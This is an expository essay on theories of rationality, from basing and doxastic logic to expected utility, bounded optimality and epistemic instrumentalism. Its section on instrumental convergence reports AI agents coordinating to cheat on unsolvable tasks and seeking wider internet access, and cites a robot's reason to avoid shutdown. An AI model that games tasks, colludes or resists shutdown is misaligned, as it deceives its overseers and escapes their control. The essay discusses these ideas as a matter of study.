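In another of Turri's cases, a juror has strong evidence that a defendant is guilty, but relies on a tea-leaf reading to judge that the evidence is strong. A defender of basing could reply that her belief rests partly on the tea leaves, which are an additional, bad reason. That reply doesn't work for Lacy, whose only reasons are the two good premises.

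The obvious fix is to require that a belief be *properly* based on the evidence. Firth had already written that a belief must be based on the evidence "in a rational way", which Lacy's is not. But this requirement explains little without an account of what makes basing proper. Following a good rule of inference may not be enough. Silva imagines a juror who reasons correctly from the evidence to the defendant's guilt, just after a leading expert has mistakenly told her that the evidence doesn't make guilt likely. She admits that the expert is more likely to be right than she is, but still believes the defendant is guilty. Silva and Oliveira find it intuitive that she is not doxastically justified.

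Some philosophers would say that the expert's opinion cancelled the support her evidence gave the belief. Others think the support remains, and conclude that proper basing requires her to have no good reason to think that her evidence fails to support the belief. The software agent in Agolli's example is in much the same position, since it kept a sound conclusion after a reliable evaluator had warned against it.

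### Why basing may not be necessary

Wedgwood believes that his paternal grandmother was born Diana Hawkshaw. Presumably a relative told him this when he was a child, but he doesn't remember it, so neither the conversation nor a memory of it is part of his current evidence. Most people have many beliefs like this about history, geography and language, and it would be strange to call them all irrational.

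John Pollock and Joseph Cruz suggest that a belief of this kind is based on seeming to remember that it is true. Wedgwood doubts that seeming to remember something differs from retrieving the belief itself from memory, in which case the belief would be its own basis. One could also reply that the belief is still based on the original conversation, since memory has preserved its effect. Goldman holds a view of this sort, on which a belief can stay justified because of its history long after the person has forgotten the evidence. But Feldman and Conee require a belief to be based on evidence the person has at the time, so they could not give this reply without changing their definition. Wedgwood's example is therefore a stronger objection to requiring a basis in present evidence than to requiring a basis at all.

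There are other apparent exceptions. Every body of evidence entails every logical truth, so it is odd to say that someone believes a logical truth because of their particular evidence. Turri thinks that nobody needs a reason to be justified in believing that they exist.

Credences raise a further problem because, under conditionalisation, the credence an agent should have depends on both its earlier credences and its new evidence. Basing a credence on the evidence accounts for only the second. Wedgwood points out that someone could base their credences on their evidence without any tendency to conditionalise, and match the rule on one occasion by chance.

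Wedgwood doubts that a defender of basing could exclude flukes by requiring credences to be based on both the new evidence and the earlier credences. The pump example supports this doubt. An *adding agent* raises its credence in a crack by 0.27 whenever the alarm sounds. With the original pump, it uses both its prior of 0.05 and the alarm to reach 0.32, which is correct only because the numbers happen to match. On a newer type of pump, where only 1% of seals are cracked, the same alarm supports a credence of about 0.08, but the adding agent moves from 0.01 to 0.28.

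### Rational dispositions

Wedgwood uses Aristotle's contrast between doing a just act and acting justly to explain his alternative to basing. On his account, a rationally held belief must be rational, at least to a significant degree, for the thinker to have. It must also come from a disposition that tends, and not by accident, to produce attitudes that are rational for the thinker to have. Such a disposition links a type of situation, which can include the thinker's experiences and past attitudes, to the attitudes the thinker forms in response.

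Ponens's disposition to accept arguments of the form modus ponens rarely leads him astray. Lacy's disposition to draw any conclusion from any premises would nearly always give him beliefs that his evidence doesn't support. The account also covers the belief about the grandmother's name, if a disposition to retain well-supported beliefs in memory counts as rational. Silva and Oliveira treat Wedgwood's view as an account of what basing is, while Wedgwood presents it as a replacement for basing, so part of this disagreement may be about the word "basing".

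Goldman's account requires reliability in producing true beliefs. Wedgwood's similar account instead requires a disposition that reliably produces beliefs that are rational for the thinker to have, whether or not they are true. Goldman considers a world in which a benevolent demon makes most wishes come true, so that wishful thinking reliably produces true beliefs. He isn't sure whether those beliefs would be justified. On Wedgwood's account, if the people in that world have no evidence of the demon, they do not hold their wishful beliefs rationally. A drawback is that Wedgwood needs a separate theory of which beliefs are rational for a thinker to have, such as evidentialism or the norms for credences.

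### Degrees of doxastic rationality

Nobody's dispositions are perfect, so Wedgwood allows them to be more or less rational. He assumes that we can measure how rational an attitude is in a thinker's situation, and he ranks dispositions by their expected rationality, which is the average over possible results, weighted by probability. If one disposition always yields attitudes that are 80% rational, its expected rationality is 80%. If another has an even chance of yielding attitudes that are 90% or 60% rational, its expected rationality is 75%. The first disposition is more rational, although the second sometimes yields a more rational attitude. A belief is rationally held, without qualification, if it comes from a disposition that is rational enough. One possible threshold is the highest degree that most human beings could feasibly achieve.

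Wedgwood applies this to an example from Sinan Dogramaci. Before doing any calculation, it seems rational to have a credence of 0.1 that the trillionth digit of π is a 2. Probabilism, however, allows only a credence of 1 if the digit is a 2 and 0 if it isn't. But someone who immediately became certain of the right answer could only have guessed. Someone who gives each of the ten possible digits a credence of 0.1 has a total Brier penalty of

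(1 − 0.1)² + 9 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9

A credence of 0.5 in each digit would have a penalty of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. The disposition to spread credence evenly is the best available to an ordinary person, so Wedgwood says that such a person can rationally hold the credence of 0.1, even though it is far from the ideal credence.

This breaks the usual rule that doxastic rationality implies propositional rationality. Anyone who wants to keep the three-part definition can either deny that the credence of 0.1 is doxastically rational or measure support by a standard that doesn't require logical omniscience. The second option seems better for judging real reasoners.

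### The generality problem

On Wedgwood's account, whether someone holds a belief rationally depends on what a disposition would produce across a range of possible cases, just as a substance can be poisonous even if nobody has ever swallowed it. A critic might object that whether someone holds a belief rationally today can't depend on how their past beliefs turned out, but Wedgwood replies that his account doesn't rely on a track record.

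Choosing that range causes more trouble. Feldman and Conee raised a version of this problem against theories like Goldman's. One night Jones looks out of his window and sees a bright disc. It is a luminous frisbee, and he clearly remembers giving one to his daughter, but he likes the idea of visitors from space and manages to believe he is seeing a flying saucer. The process behind his belief counts both as forming beliefs by sight, which is generally reliable, and as ignoring obvious counterevidence, which is not. Until someone specifies which type of process matters, the theory has no definite implication for Jones's belief.

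Wedgwood answers that a disposition has its own range of cases, because it links a general type of situation to a general type of response. He adds that people who discuss a belief may have a narrower range in mind, and what they say is then true or false relative to that range.

The first part of the answer works well for the adding agent. Its disposition is to add 0.27 after any alarm, whatever its prior, so the relevant cases include pumps where this gives the wrong result. But the second part could undo this if the engineers in a conversation care only about the original type of pump, because adding 0.27 after an alarm always gives the right credence for those pumps. The agent's credence would then count as rationally held, though it is the kind of fluke that Wedgwood set out to exclude. He could insist that a fair range must include pumps with other crack rates, but he would need a reason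 that doesn't depend on what the engineers have in mind.

### Whether support or good reasoning comes first

Like Goldman, Turri reverses the usual order of explanation, and he takes the case of Lacy as a reason to do so. He proposes that a proposition is justified for someone because they have some way of coming to believe it that would make their belief doxastically justified. Lacy can presumably use modus ponens, which would explain why the proposition that the Spurs will win is justified for him even though he reached his belief by a terrible rule.

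Turri's proposal would change one of the verdicts on the pump agents. A fault prevents the default agent's evidence from affecting its credence, so the agent cannot reach 0.32 in the right way. If Turri is right, a credence of 0.32 is not even propositionally justified for it. If support depends only on the evidence, that credence is propositionally justified and the fault lies in the connection between evidence and credence, which is a more useful diagnosis for an engineer.

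Neta discusses a case from Declan Smithies that also separates the two ideas. I might have strong meteorological evidence that it will rain and strong psychological evidence that I don't believe it will. Together they support the proposition "It will rain and I do not believe that it will rain". But I can't sensibly believe this, because believing it would involve believing that it will rain. My evidence supports a proposition that I have no good way to believe, so evidential support can't just mean having a good way to believe something.

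### Two other uses of "doxastic"

Some philosophers use "doxastic rationality" for the rationality of belief in general. In *Belief's Minimal Rationality*, Bergamaschi Ganapini discusses the view that an attitude is a belief only if it is mostly doxastically rational. Here, a doxastically rational attitude responds to relevant evidence, combines with other beliefs to produce new ones, and guides action when combined with a suitable desire. She admits that including action is slightly odd, and she rejects the view as too strict because people have many stubborn or idle beliefs. The passive agent's credence is defective by this broad standard because it doesn't lead the agent to shut the pump down. Under the three-part definition, that failure is instrumental and nothing is wrong with the credence.

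*Doxastic logic* is a branch of formal logic that studies patterns among an agent's beliefs. It uses B*p* to mean "the agent believes that *p*". The standard system, KD45, takes its name from its four axioms:

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| K | B(*p* → *q*) → (B*p* → B*q*) | If the agent believes that *p* implies *q*, and believes *p*, then it believes *q*. |
| D | ¬(B*p* ∧ B¬*p*) | The agent never believes both *p* and not-*p*. |
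| 4 | B*p* → BB*p* | If the agent believes *p*, it believes that it believes *p*. |
| 5 | ¬B*p* → B¬B*p* | If the agent doesn't believe *p*, it believes that it doesn't believe *p*. |

The system also has a rule that the agent believes every theorem. Axiom K concerns inference, D concerns consistency, and 4 and 5 concern introspection. The system has no axiom that the agent's beliefs are true, which is the main difference from the usual logics of knowledge.

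None of the axioms is about evidence, and an agent can easily satisfy them all without any. Suppose there is a non-empty set of possible situations and that in every situation, inside the set or not, the agent believes exactly the propositions that are true throughout the set. If *p* and "*p* implies *q*" are true throughout the set, so is *q*, which gives axiom K. No proposition is true throughout the set along with its negation, which gives D. Because the agent's beliefs are the same in every situation, the facts about what it believes and doesn't believe are also true throughout the set. The agent therefore believes those facts, which gives 4 and 5.

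This works for any such set of situations, even one picked by a random number generator. If the seal is cracked in every situation in the set, the agent will believe that it is cracked, and everything that follows from that, even if the alarm is silent and every record suggests that the seal is sound. Conversely, a careful person who misses a distant consequence of their beliefs violates the system's requirements, even if each belief rests on excellent evidence.

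*A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* also represents beliefs as sets of possibilities. In its main example, an autonomous car must turn without hitting an oncoming car, and it assumes that red cars are fast and blue cars are slow. Its sensor swaps the two colours at a distance, so it mistakes a fast red car for a slow blue one until the two cars are closer. Before and after the correction, its beliefs are consistent with its knowledge base, which contains the statements that engineers and trusted sources have given it. Engineers can also require its beliefs to be consistent with its latest observations, but a belief the car formed at random could pass that check too.

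## Instrumental rationality: taking effective means to a goal

An autonomous car that has correctly worked out how fast an oncoming car is moving must still decide whether to turn in front of it. Instrumental rationality is the standard for decisions like this. Philosophers often state it as a rule about intentions, while economists and AI researchers usually prefer a formula that compares the expected results of actions.

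### The means-end requirement

Someone who intends an end but refuses to take the means seems to be making a mistake, but only if the means is necessary. A person who intends to go to Alaska can sensibly refuse to fly if she plans to go by sea. The person must also need to *intend* the means. A dentist who knows that pulling a tooth will hurt can still pull it without intending the pain. Finally, the person must need to intend the means now. A new doctoral student, for example, doesn't yet have to intend to file the final paperwork. With these qualifications, most philosophers agree that a person violates some requirement if she intends to do E, believes that she will do E only if she now intends to do M, and doesn't intend to do M.

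Philosophers disagree about what instrumental rationality requires. On the *narrow-scope* reading, anyone who intends an end and believes that some means is necessary for it must intend that means. On the *wide-scope* reading, people must only avoid having that intention and belief without intending the means. They can do so by intending the means, giving up the end or revising the belief.

Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. On the narrow-scope reading, he must intend to kill the rival. If rational requirements determine what people ought to do, then he ought to intend a murder just because he intends to stay in power. On the wide-scope reading, he can comply by giving up his intention to stay in power. A defender of the narrow-scope reading could answer that the requirement concerns only whether the ruler's attitudes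 fit together, and that he still ought not to intend the murder.

The wide-scope reading may be too permissive. If the ruler persuaded himself, against all his evidence, that his rival is harmless, he would comply as fully as if he had abdicated. The epistemic standard forbids this wishful thinking, but the wide-scope reading doesn't explain why it seems a worse way to comply than abdicating.

It is also unclear why anyone ought to be coherent in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), Jonathan Way points to the mental effort people waste on an end they aren't really pursuing, while Michael Bratman argues that coherence is part of governing oneself. Niko Kolodny thinks the requirement only appears to have authority, because incoherent people usually go against their own view of what they have reason to do.

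### Expected utility

The means-end requirement covers necessary means, but an agent usually has to choose among several means that might not work. Even a necessary means can be a bad choice if it is unlikely to succeed. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter describe Professor Procrastinate, who ought to review a book and can do so only if he accepts the commission. But if he accepts, he will almost certainly never write it, so it is doubtful that he should accept.

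Expected utility theory takes such chances into account. It gives each possible outcome a number, its *utility*, which represents how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an action A is

EU(A) = *p*(S<sub>1</sub>) × *u*(O<sub>1</sub>) + *p*(S<sub>2</sub>) × *u*(O<sub>2</sub>) + …

where S<sub>1</sub>, S<sub>2</sub> and so on are the possible states of the world, *p* is their probability, and O<sub>1</sub>, O<sub>2</sub> and so on are the outcomes of doing A in each state. The theory recommends an action for which this sum is highest.

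Thoma's *Decision Theory* gives the example of choosing whether to spend a year living on a boat. Living on the boat has a utility of 200 if it is seaworthy and 20 if it isn't, while staying at home has a utility of 100 either way. If the boat has a 50% chance of being seaworthy, living on it has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, so it is the better choice. If that chance were below about 44%, staying at home would be better.

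### What the representation theorems prove

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern explained where the utilities in this calculation come from, and why anyone should average them, by starting with preferences between lotteries. Suppose you prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can offer you a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the odds until you like it exactly as much as Bangkok. If this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

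The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out the four axioms that make this work:

- *Completeness*: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, the agent is indifferent between B and some lottery over A and C.
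- *Independence*: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, it still does after we mix the same chance of some third option into both.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if the agent can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, like a temperature scale. The theorem assumes that the agent has preferences over every mixture of the available lotteries, and that the probabilities are given.

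Independence is the most disputed axiom, because of an example that Maurice Allais published in 1953. Someone draws one of 100 tickets at random:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because L2 guarantees $2,400, but prefer L3 to L4, because they might win nothing either way and L3 has the bigger prize. No utility function is consistent with both preferences. In each pair, tickets 35–100 pay the same in both lotteries, so they cancel out. Preferring L2 to L1 then requires 0.34*u*($2,400) to be greater than 0.33*u*($2,500) + 0.01*u*($0), while preferring L3 to L4 requires 0.34*u*($2,400) to be smaller than that sum.

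One defence of these people is that winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is a different outcome from simply winning nothing. But if we may always divide outcomes this finely, the axioms no longer rule anything out. Thoma explains that even someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C could avoid being judged irrational by treating "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" as different outcomes. John Broome proposes adding a principle about which differences between outcomes a rational agent may care about.

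Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 doesn't require probabilities to be given in advance, so it covers cases such as a climber's decision whether to attempt a summit in uncertain weather. Savage starts with states of the world, which the agent can't control, and treats an act as an assignment of an outcome to each state. One idea behind his axioms is the *sure-thing principle*, which implies that a businessman who would buy a property if the Democrat won the election, and would also buy it if the Republican won, should buy it without waiting for the result. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, there are a probability function and a utility function that represent the agent as maximising expected utility. We can interpret the probability function as the agent's credences and the utility function as its desires.

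Savage's agent must rank a vast range of acts, including impossible ones such as an act that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Later theorems need fewer such acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* reports that Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu reached essentially the same result in 2018 using only two acts that each have the same outcome in every state.

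Neither theorem shows that an agent calculates expected utilities or pursues any particular goal. If the passive agent always leaves its pump running, we can represent it as maximising a utility function that values only a running pump, even if its task was to keep costs low. Like the accuracy argument for probabilism, the representation theorems are arguments for coherence, and an agent can be coherent while failing at its task.

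### The textbook rational agent

AI researchers first adopted a logical version of the instrumental standard. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* traces it to John McCarthy, who proposed in 1958 that an agent should take any action it believes is guaranteed to achieve one of its goals. This rule gives no guidance when the agent believes no action is guaranteed to work. Russell and Norvig's definition is much closer to expected utility theory. It requires the best expected performance given the agent's built-in knowledge and everything it has perceived so far.

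The main example in *Intelligent Agents* is a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It cleans its square if the square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other one. Suppose it earns a point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, and clean squares stay clean. Then no other agent has a higher expected score, so this agent is rational. If it also loses a point for every move, the same agent is irrational, because it keeps moving back and forth between two clean squares.

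The designer chooses this performance measure and can choose badly. If the vacuum cleaner were scored on the amount of dirt it collected, it could rationally raise its score by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. Russell and Norvig therefore advise designers to reward the result they want, such as a clean floor, instead of the behaviour they expect to produce it. The score should also depend on the state of the environment instead of the agent's opinion of its work, because otherwise the agent could get a perfect score by deluding itself.

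This standard differs from the means-end requirement, which concerns ends the agent itself intends. The vacuum cleaner has no representation of its score and doesn't need one, although some theorems imply that an agent must have a world model if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals. The vacuum cleaner also can't comply by giving up its end, as the ruler could by abdicating, because the designer's measure would still apply.

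### Agents that commit to plans

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) architectures have the agent settle on a plan and, within limits, stick to it, whereas a textbook agent can reconsider its choice after every new percept. They draw on Bratman's work from the 1980s, in which he argued that people form intentions partly because they don't have time to keep reconsidering every decision. As Kibble explains in *Communication Breakdown*, beliefs in these architectures are data structures that represent parts of the world, desires represent preferences, and intentions represent the agent's current course of action. BDI doesn't specify how the agent should form its beliefs, which was a central question for John Pollock's OSCAR program.

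Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, who formalised the architecture in the early 1990s, distinguished three levels of commitment. Suppose the pump agent has shut down the pump and started replacing the seal. With *blind* commitment, it keeps trying until it believes the new seal is in place, even if it learns there are no spares. With *single-minded* commitment, it stops once it believes it can't succeed. With *open-minded* commitment, it also stops if it no longer has the goal, perhaps because the operators have decided to scrap the pump.

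How firmly an agent should commit to its plans depends on its environment. In simulations by David Kinny and Georgeff, agents that rarely reconsidered their plans did well when the world changed slowly, while agents that reconsidered often did better when it changed fast.

Kibble argues that the BDI model defines rationality too narrowly. A BDI agent can count as rational even if it can't give reasons for its actions or respond when someone challenges them. Jürgen Habermas considers these abilities to be as fundamental to rationality as knowing facts and choosing effective means.

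### A chess program with a clock

Commitment saves thinking time, but it doesn't determine how much thinking is worthwhile. Russell distinguishes four notions of rationality that treat this question differently. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* illustrates them with a chess program that loses if its clock runs out.

A program with *perfect rationality* would maximise its expected utility at every moment, given its information. In tournament chess, it would have to choose the best move without taking any time to compute it, which no program on an ordinary computer can do.

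*Calculative rationality* requires only that a program eventually return what would have been the best choice when it started computing. A program that searches every possible line of play to the end of the game meets this standard, even if it runs out of time and loses every game. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) describes the notion as a requirement of computability but not of complexity, meaning that some program must be able to find the answer, but there is no limit on how long it may take.

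*Metalevel rationality* applies to how a game-playing program thinks as well as to the move it chooses. If each move has a time limit, a metalevel-rational program examines the positions that lead it to the best move it could find within that limit. In 1971, I. J. Good described this idea as maximising expected utility while accounting for the time and effort that deliberation takes. But choosing which positions to examine also takes time, and is often harder than choosing a move.

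Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi list Herbert Simon's *bounded rationality* in place of instrumental rationality. Simon's agents stop searching once they find an option that is good enough. For example, a chess program of this kind might play the first move it found that won a pawn. This saves time, but the program could miss a checkmate that it would have found with a little more search.

*Bounded optimality* applies to the whole program instead of to individual moves or calculations. For a machine M and a set of environments E, the bounded-optimal program is

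*l*<sub>opt</sub> = argmax<sub>*l*</sub> V(*l*, M, E)

This means the program *l* with the highest expected performance V in those environments, out of all the programs M can run. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has 2<sup>26</sup> bits, so it can hold 2 to the power of 2<sup>26</sup> programs. That number is finite, so at least one of them must have the best expected results under tournament conditions. That program may still play a poor move in some positions, if avoiding the mistake would weaken its play more elsewhere.

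Russell and Subramanian work out bounded-optimal programs for a simpler type of problem, and one of their examples carries over to chess. Suppose a program has three search routines, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and find moves with expected values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. When time runs out, the program plays the best move it has found, and it scores nothing if no routine has finished. With a known limit of six seconds, it should run the five-second routine.

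Now suppose the limit is equally likely to fall at any point in the next ten seconds. The seven-second routine finds the best moves but has only a 30% chance of finishing, so running it alone has an expected value of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The five-second routine has a 50% chance of finishing and an expected value of 0.25. No sequence of the three routines does better, so the agent should run the five-second routine rather than the seven-second one.

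Bounded optimality sets a standard that some program can always meet, but it doesn't identify that program, and Russell and Subramanian don't offer one for chess. They also define a weaker standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. Roughly, a program meets it if, on hard enough problems, it would do as well on a machine faster by some fixed factor as the best program does on the original machine.

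### Goals the standard does not assess

All these notions take the agent's goal as given. Thoma notes that expected utility theory rules out certain combinations of preferences but does not restrict what an agent's ends can be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war. He knows that pressing a button will start one, so he intends to press it. His intentions are coherent, so calling him irrational requires a further theory about which ends are worth having.

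The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* relies on this separation between means and ends. It holds that an agent with almost any level of intelligence can have almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, so someone who thinks that fully rational agents must have good ends can still accept the thesis. They would have to show that skill at means-end reasoning tends to improve an agent's goals in order to reject it.

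In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) argue that this conception of machine rationality is too narrow. They start from Russell's own criticism of designing machines to pursue fixed objectives. People rarely manage to specify exactly what they want, so, like King Midas, they may get what they asked for and regret it. Russell proposes that machines should pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain about what those are, which gives the machines a reason to ask for guidance and to let people switch them off.

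Wright and Sparks think this doesn't go far enough, because people sometimes want things that are bad or pointless. They think a machine should be able to judge which ends are good, and that a machine isn't really intelligent if it doesn't do what there is good reason to do, however well it satisfies human preferences. They also argue that responding to reasons would explain why a machine should be uncertain about people's ends, whereas Russell adds that uncertainty only to solve a particular problem.

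A defender of the narrower standard can reply that it is much easier to specify and test, partly because behaviour is easier to observe than reasoning. Russell and Norvig's readers can prove that no other agent outscores the vacuum cleaner. To test whether a machine responds correctly to reasons about ends, evaluators would first have to agree on what those reasons are. A machine that misjudged ends would also be more dangerous if it were skilled at choosing means.

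This is a good reason to test for instrumental rationality separately, but such a test cannot detect a bad goal. The vacuum cleaner that keeps dumping its dirt would get a perfect score. Someone still has to assess the performance measure, and Wright and Sparks disagree with Russell about whether the machine should help do so.

Bostrom also argues for *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. In Russell's example, a robot that has to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it's off. Some evidence comes from a 2026 incident in which more than 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated to cheat on tasks they couldn't solve legitimately. Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the incident with other researchers from METR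 and Redwood Research, said that the agents also worked to get better internet access because it might be generally useful. The main criticism of the thesis is that a means can be useful for many goals without being the best choice for most of them, since it may take too much effort or get in the way. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow modelled agents with randomly selected desires. He found that instrumental rationality favours preserving one's desires, leaving less to chance and keeping more choices open, but he found no general bias towards self-preservation or acquiring resources.

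## Whether epistemic norms reduce to instrumental ones

If one of an agent's goals is to believe truths and avoid falsehoods, then following the evidence might be an effective means to it. The epistemic standard would then be the instrumental standard applied to that goal. Philosophers call this view *epistemic instrumentalism*. Part of its appeal is that it makes the authority of evidence less mysterious. W. V. Quine described the study of epistemic norms as a branch of engineering. In his view, once we choose truth or accurate prediction as the goal, science can find out which methods achieve it.

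### Two claims with one name

Côté-Bouchard, in *Two Types of Epistemic Instrumentalism*, shows that the name covers two independent claims. *Norm-instrumentalism* concerns what epistemic norms tell people to do:

1. Instrumental rationality consists in taking the means to one's ends.
2. Some ends are distinctively epistemic, such as believing what is true and not believing what is false.
3. Epistemic rationality consists in taking the means to one's epistemic ends.

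*Source-instrumentalism* concerns why anyone should follow epistemic norms, whatever those norms turn out to be:

1. People have ends of many kinds, including practical ones.
2. Having an end gives a person a reason to take the means to it.
3. Following epistemic norms is a means to people's ends.
4. People therefore have reason to follow epistemic norms, because and only so far as doing so serves their ends.

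Someone could accept norm-instrumentalism and still reject source-instrumentalism, for example by holding that we ought to take the means to true belief because true beliefs are good in themselves. Conversely, someone could think that the norms require us to follow the evidence whatever our goals, but that a scientist has reason to obey them because she wants to be famous and following the evidence will help. Similarly, if a law applies only to adults, your age determines whether it covers you, but not whether you have good reason to obey it.

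The distinction between source-instrumentalism and norm-instrumentalism matters because the best-known arguments for instrumentalism support only the former. Quine treats normative epistemology as a kind of engineering, which tells us that we ought to take the means to true belief. A critic can ask what makes that "ought" a scientific matter, and norm-instrumentalism does not explain this.

Christopher Cowie argues for source-instrumentalism, the view that evidence has authority over belief because following it is useful. Following the evidence is extremely useful in practice, and if its authority had nothing to do with usefulness, it would be a remarkable coincidence that both favoured the same beliefs. Source-instrumentalists have no such coincidence to explain. But the usefulness of epistemic norms doesn't show that the norms themselves refer to anyone's goals. An opponent could also try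 to explain both the authority and the usefulness of evidence by its connection to truth. On this account, evidence has authority because it indicates what is true, and it is useful because people who act on true beliefs tend to succeed. The opponent would then have to explain why truth should have authority over belief.

### Kelly's objection

In 2003, Thomas Kelly objected that evidence seems to bear on what people should believe even when they have no goal that a true belief would serve. Côté-Bouchard gives two examples, the second adapted from Kelly. In the first, Nancy has no desire to know the official beverage of Delaware, but her friend Brett, whom she knows to be extremely reliable, tells her that it is milk. In the second, Max has missed the finale of his favourite series and badly wants to avoid learning how it ends before he watches it tonight, but a colleague comes in shouting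 that one of the characters dies.

Nancy's indifference doesn't seem to affect what she should believe about Delaware's state beverage, and Max's wish to stay ignorant doesn't seem to affect what he should believe about the character. If epistemic rationality consisted in taking the means to one's epistemic ends, no belief about the beverage could be epistemically rational or irrational for Nancy, who has no such end. Yet it is rational for her to believe that it is milk and irrational to believe that it isn't. Norm-instrumentalism therefore seems to be false.

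To use the example against source-instrumentalism, Kelly's supporters need the further premise that Nancy has a genuine *reason* to follow her evidence, even though doing so serves none of her ends. This premise is easier to deny, since an instrumentalist can agree that epistemic norms favour believing Brett but deny that Nancy has any reason to care about those norms in this case.

### Looking for a goal that everyone has

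One way to answer Kelly is to argue that Nancy and Max do have a relevant goal, perhaps a standing desire for truth that everyone shares. But few people, if any, want to know every truth. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, points out that even people who value knowledge for its own sake have no wish to avoid false beliefs about how many blades of grass are on his lawn.

Instrumentalists might reply that the relevant goals are practical, since any truth could one day help someone work out how to get something they want. Nancy, for example, might need to know about Delaware for a quiz. Côté-Bouchard explains that this reply can't rescue norm-instrumentalism, because a belief that serves a practical end is practically rational, which Kelly could accept. As a defence of source-instrumentalism, the reply makes the reasons for belief too weak. A remote chance of a quiz question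 gives Nancy only a very slight reason to believe Brett, whereas his testimony strongly supports the belief. Max's case is even harder for this defence, because believing his colleague would frustrate his only relevant goal.

In *The true, the good and the justified*, Gélineau (2025) raises a related problem for tying justification to the value of true beliefs. A true belief about someone we love matters far more to us than a true belief about an entry in an old phone book. If justification depended on that value, a belief about a loved one might need less evidence to be justified. Reliabilists such as Goldman apply the same test to both beliefs.

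Other instrumentalists appeal to general policies, much as rule-utilitarians judge an action by the rule it follows. Believing his colleague does Max no good today, but a policy of following the evidence will benefit him over his lifetime. This reply has some force, because people can rarely tell in advance which beliefs will matter, but sometimes they can. Discussing a similar argument about testimony, Papineau says that the reasons for a good rule of thumb don't show that we should follow it when we know those reasons don't apply. Max would do slightly better with a policy of following the evidence about everything except television finales, if he could manage it. The appeal to policies also doesn't help norm-instrumentalism, because a policy's long-term benefits don't give Nancy an epistemic end concerning Delaware.

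A more promising defence of norm-instrumentalism starts from the idea that belief by its nature aims at truth. If it does, Nancy acquires the goal of being right about the beverage as soon as she believes anything about it. Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen has proposed a norm that fits this idea. Roughly, people ought to ensure that if they believe something with the aim of getting the truth about it, they base the belief on adequate evidence. He also suggests that epistemic norms permit beliefs without requiring them, so Nancy may believe Brett but doesn't have to.

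However, a goal that Nancy acquires by forming a belief can't explain why her evidence supported that belief before she formed it. The goal may also lack authority over what she ought to believe. Papineau agrees that belief aims at truth in the sense that evolution shaped beliefs to carry information that helps people satisfy their desires. But evolution also gave people hormones that make them aggressive when they compete, and it doesn't follow that they ought to be aggressive.

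Côté-Bouchard raises a wider doubt about the premise that having an end gives a person a reason to take the means to it, which many philosophers reject. For example, a ruler's intention to stay in power doesn't obviously give him a reason to kill his rival. Source-instrumentalists would have to defend this premise even if following the evidence always served everyone's ends.

### Trading one belief for many

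*Teleological* theories avoid Kelly's objection because they set truth as the goal, whether or not the believer cares about it. On these theories, a belief is justified if the way someone formed it is conducive to truth. Bondy (2012), in *The Instrumental Conception of Epistemic Rationality*, notes that philosophers don't clearly distinguish teleological theories from instrumental ones. Teleological theories face a different objection, which Firth raised in an early form and Selim Berker has developed.

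Suppose an atheist needs a research grant from a religious foundation that funds only people who believe in God. She has weighed the evidence and concluded that there is no God. If she could get herself to believe in God, she would win the grant and go on to form many true beliefs about important matters. So if her goal is to have true beliefs, it seems she should believe in God, even though that belief would plainly be unjustified.

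Reliabilists can reply that they assess the process behind a belief, not what the belief leads to. Berker answers by describing a process that produces the belief that a number isn't prime whenever someone wonders whether it is. Only 78,498 of the first million whole numbers are prime, so over that range the process is right more than 92% of the time. But someone who used it to conclude that 7 is not prime would not be justified.

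Another response to the grant case restricts the goal to the present. Richard Foley describes the epistemic goal as *now* believing truths and *now* not believing falsehoods, which would exclude anything the atheist learns after she gets the money. Hilary Greaves gives a case that this restriction doesn't exclude. Emily is in a garden, watching a child play on the grass. Ten more children are in a summerhouse nearby. They can read her mind, and if her credence that there is a child in front of her is *q*, each of them has a 1 − *q*/2 chance of coming out to play.

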